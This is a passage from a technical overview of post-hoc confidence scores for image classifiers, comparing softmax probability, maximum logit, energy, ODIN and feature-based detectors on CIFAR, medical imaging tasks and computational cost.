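| Test images | CIFAR-10 network, MSP | CIFAR-10 network, maximum logit | CIFAR-100 network, MSP | CIFAR-100 network, maximum logit |
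|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test images | 5.62 | 6.38 | 70.2 | 87.6 |
| Corrupted test images | 93.0 | 94.0 | 289 | 312 |
| New classes from the other CIFAR dataset | 226 | 221 | 312 | 318 |
| New classes from TinyImageNet | 198 | 191 | 321 | 270 |
| New classes from SVHN | 429 | 421 | 533 | 544 |

MSP did better on ordinary and corrupted images for both networks. The gap was wider on iWildCam, a set of wildlife camera photographs, where AURC was 62.3 for MSP and 90.2 for the maximum logit. The maximum logit did better on new classes for the CIFAR-10 network, but results were mixed for CIFAR-100. Jaeger and colleagues conclude that no published method they tested beat softmax confidence across the full range of realistic failures. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier's results for misclassified images agree, including those for a vision transformer.

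Different scores suit the two tasks because they measure different things. Suppose one image has logits of 12, 11.5 and 0 for cat, dog and truck, and another has 5, −2 and −3. The first strongly resembles two known classes, so it is probably familiar but may well be mislabelled. Its MSP is 62% and its maximum logit is 12. The second has one clear label but weak support for it, with an MSP of 99.9% and a maximum logit of 5. A threshold on MSP rejects the first image before the second, which makes sense if both are ID and the concern is a wrong label. If the concern is an unknown class, it makes sense to reject the second image first, as a threshold on the maximum logit does.

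Cattelan and Silva show that softmax confidence isn't always the best score for detecting a classifier's mistakes. They compared more than 20 post-hoc scores on 84 ImageNet classifiers, some of which had very poor softmax confidence. After tuning, the scores detected mistakes about equally well for classifiers of similar accuracy. The classifiers that improved most tended to be underconfident, like torchvision's second ResNet-50.

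This result is consistent with the explanation above because the study's normalised score, like softmax, measures how far the top class stands out from the others and ignores the level and scale that affect the plain maximum logit. The result also means that accuracy is a good guide to failure detection after tuning, although it is a poor guide to OOD detection across training recipes.

A system that needs to catch both kinds of error can use two thresholds, one for MSP and one for the maximum logit, and reject an image that fails either. If each threshold rejects 2.5% of held-out ID images, together they reject at most 5%.

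### Medical images

Gutbrod and colleagues tested 24 post-hoc detectors on three medical tasks: recognising dividing cells in tissue slides (MIDOG), identifying instruments in videos of gallbladder surgery (PhaKIR), and distinguishing brain scans of healthy people from those of people with Alzheimer's disease (OASIS-3). The near-OOD data included other cancer types, other surgical instruments and scans showing strokes. The table gives near-OOD AUROC first and far-OOD AUROC second.

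| Score | MIDOG | PhaKIR | OASIS-3 | Mean, near-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 55.9% / 80.9% | 50.2% / 32.5% | 53.5% / 78.5% | 53.2% |
| Calibrated temperature | 56.1% / 81.4% | 48.7% / 32.5% | 53.5% / 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Maximum logit | 56.6% / 83.0% | 40.2% / 34.3% | 49.5% / 69.7% | 48.7% |
| Energy score | 56.9% / 84.5% | 40.2% / 34.3% | 49.4% / 69.7% | 48.8% |
| ODIN | 61.4% / 85.1% | 41.8% / 71.8% | 59.5% / 58.6% | 54.2% |
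| ViM | 62.7% / 84.8% | 81.1% / 55.3% | 98.4% / 100% | 80.7% |

On near-OOD data, the logit-based scores are close to chance on average. The maximum logit does slightly better than MSP on the tissue slides but 10 points worse on the surgical instruments, where both scores tend to rate far-OOD images as more in-distribution than the actual in-distribution images. MSP and calibrated temperature give identical results on OASIS-3, as expected from their formulas when a classifier has only two classes.

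Detectors that use the feature vector did much better. ViM averaged 80.7%, although it had trailed MSP on near-OOD data for ImageNet-1K. Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that medical images vary less and have fewer classes, which may produce more compact groups of features, but they leave testing this to future research.

Part of the gap may come from the choice of OOD data. The best detector, which measures distances in several layers, averaged 96.1% on near-OOD data but did much worse on a cancer type imaged with the same scanner as the ID slides. Its high average therefore depends partly on detecting differences in equipment, which a classifier's logits may not reflect. Detectors with adjustable settings also had an advantage because they were tuned on separate images from the same near-OOD datasets. MSP and the maximum logit have no settings to tune.

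Even with these reservations, the logit-based scores are still unusable on the surgical videos. The threshold procedure wouldn't reveal the problem, because it would still accept 95% of held-out ID images. Someone adopting a score in a new field therefore needs at least a small sample of plausible OOD images to check that they tend to score lower than ID images.

### Running cost

Most of the computation is in running the classifier, which the system has to do anyway. The softmax scores, maximum logit and energy score add only a few operations on the K logits.

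| Score | Setup besides the threshold | Work for each input |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | None | One forward pass and a softmax |
| Calibrated temperature | Fit T on labelled ID images | One forward pass, K divisions and a softmax |
| Maximum logit | None | One forward pass and a search for the largest logit |
| Energy score | None at T = 1 | One forward pass and a sum of exponentials |
| ODIN | Choose T and the perturbation size ε | Two forward passes and one backward pass |

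Zhang and colleagues note that MSP and the maximum logit need little or no extra memory. A distance-based detector such as KNN has to store feature vectors from in-distribution images, which takes space and can expose private training data. Using a separate threshold for each class adds only one stored number per class.

If the backward pass takes about as long as a forward pass, ODIN takes roughly three times as long as MSP. It must also keep the network's intermediate values in memory until the backward pass finishes, and it needs access to the network's weights, whereas the other scores need only its logits. Guarrera and colleagues warn that this kind of input processing can cause unacceptable delays in real-time systems. Without the perturbation, the high-temperature softmax score requires about as much computation as MSP.
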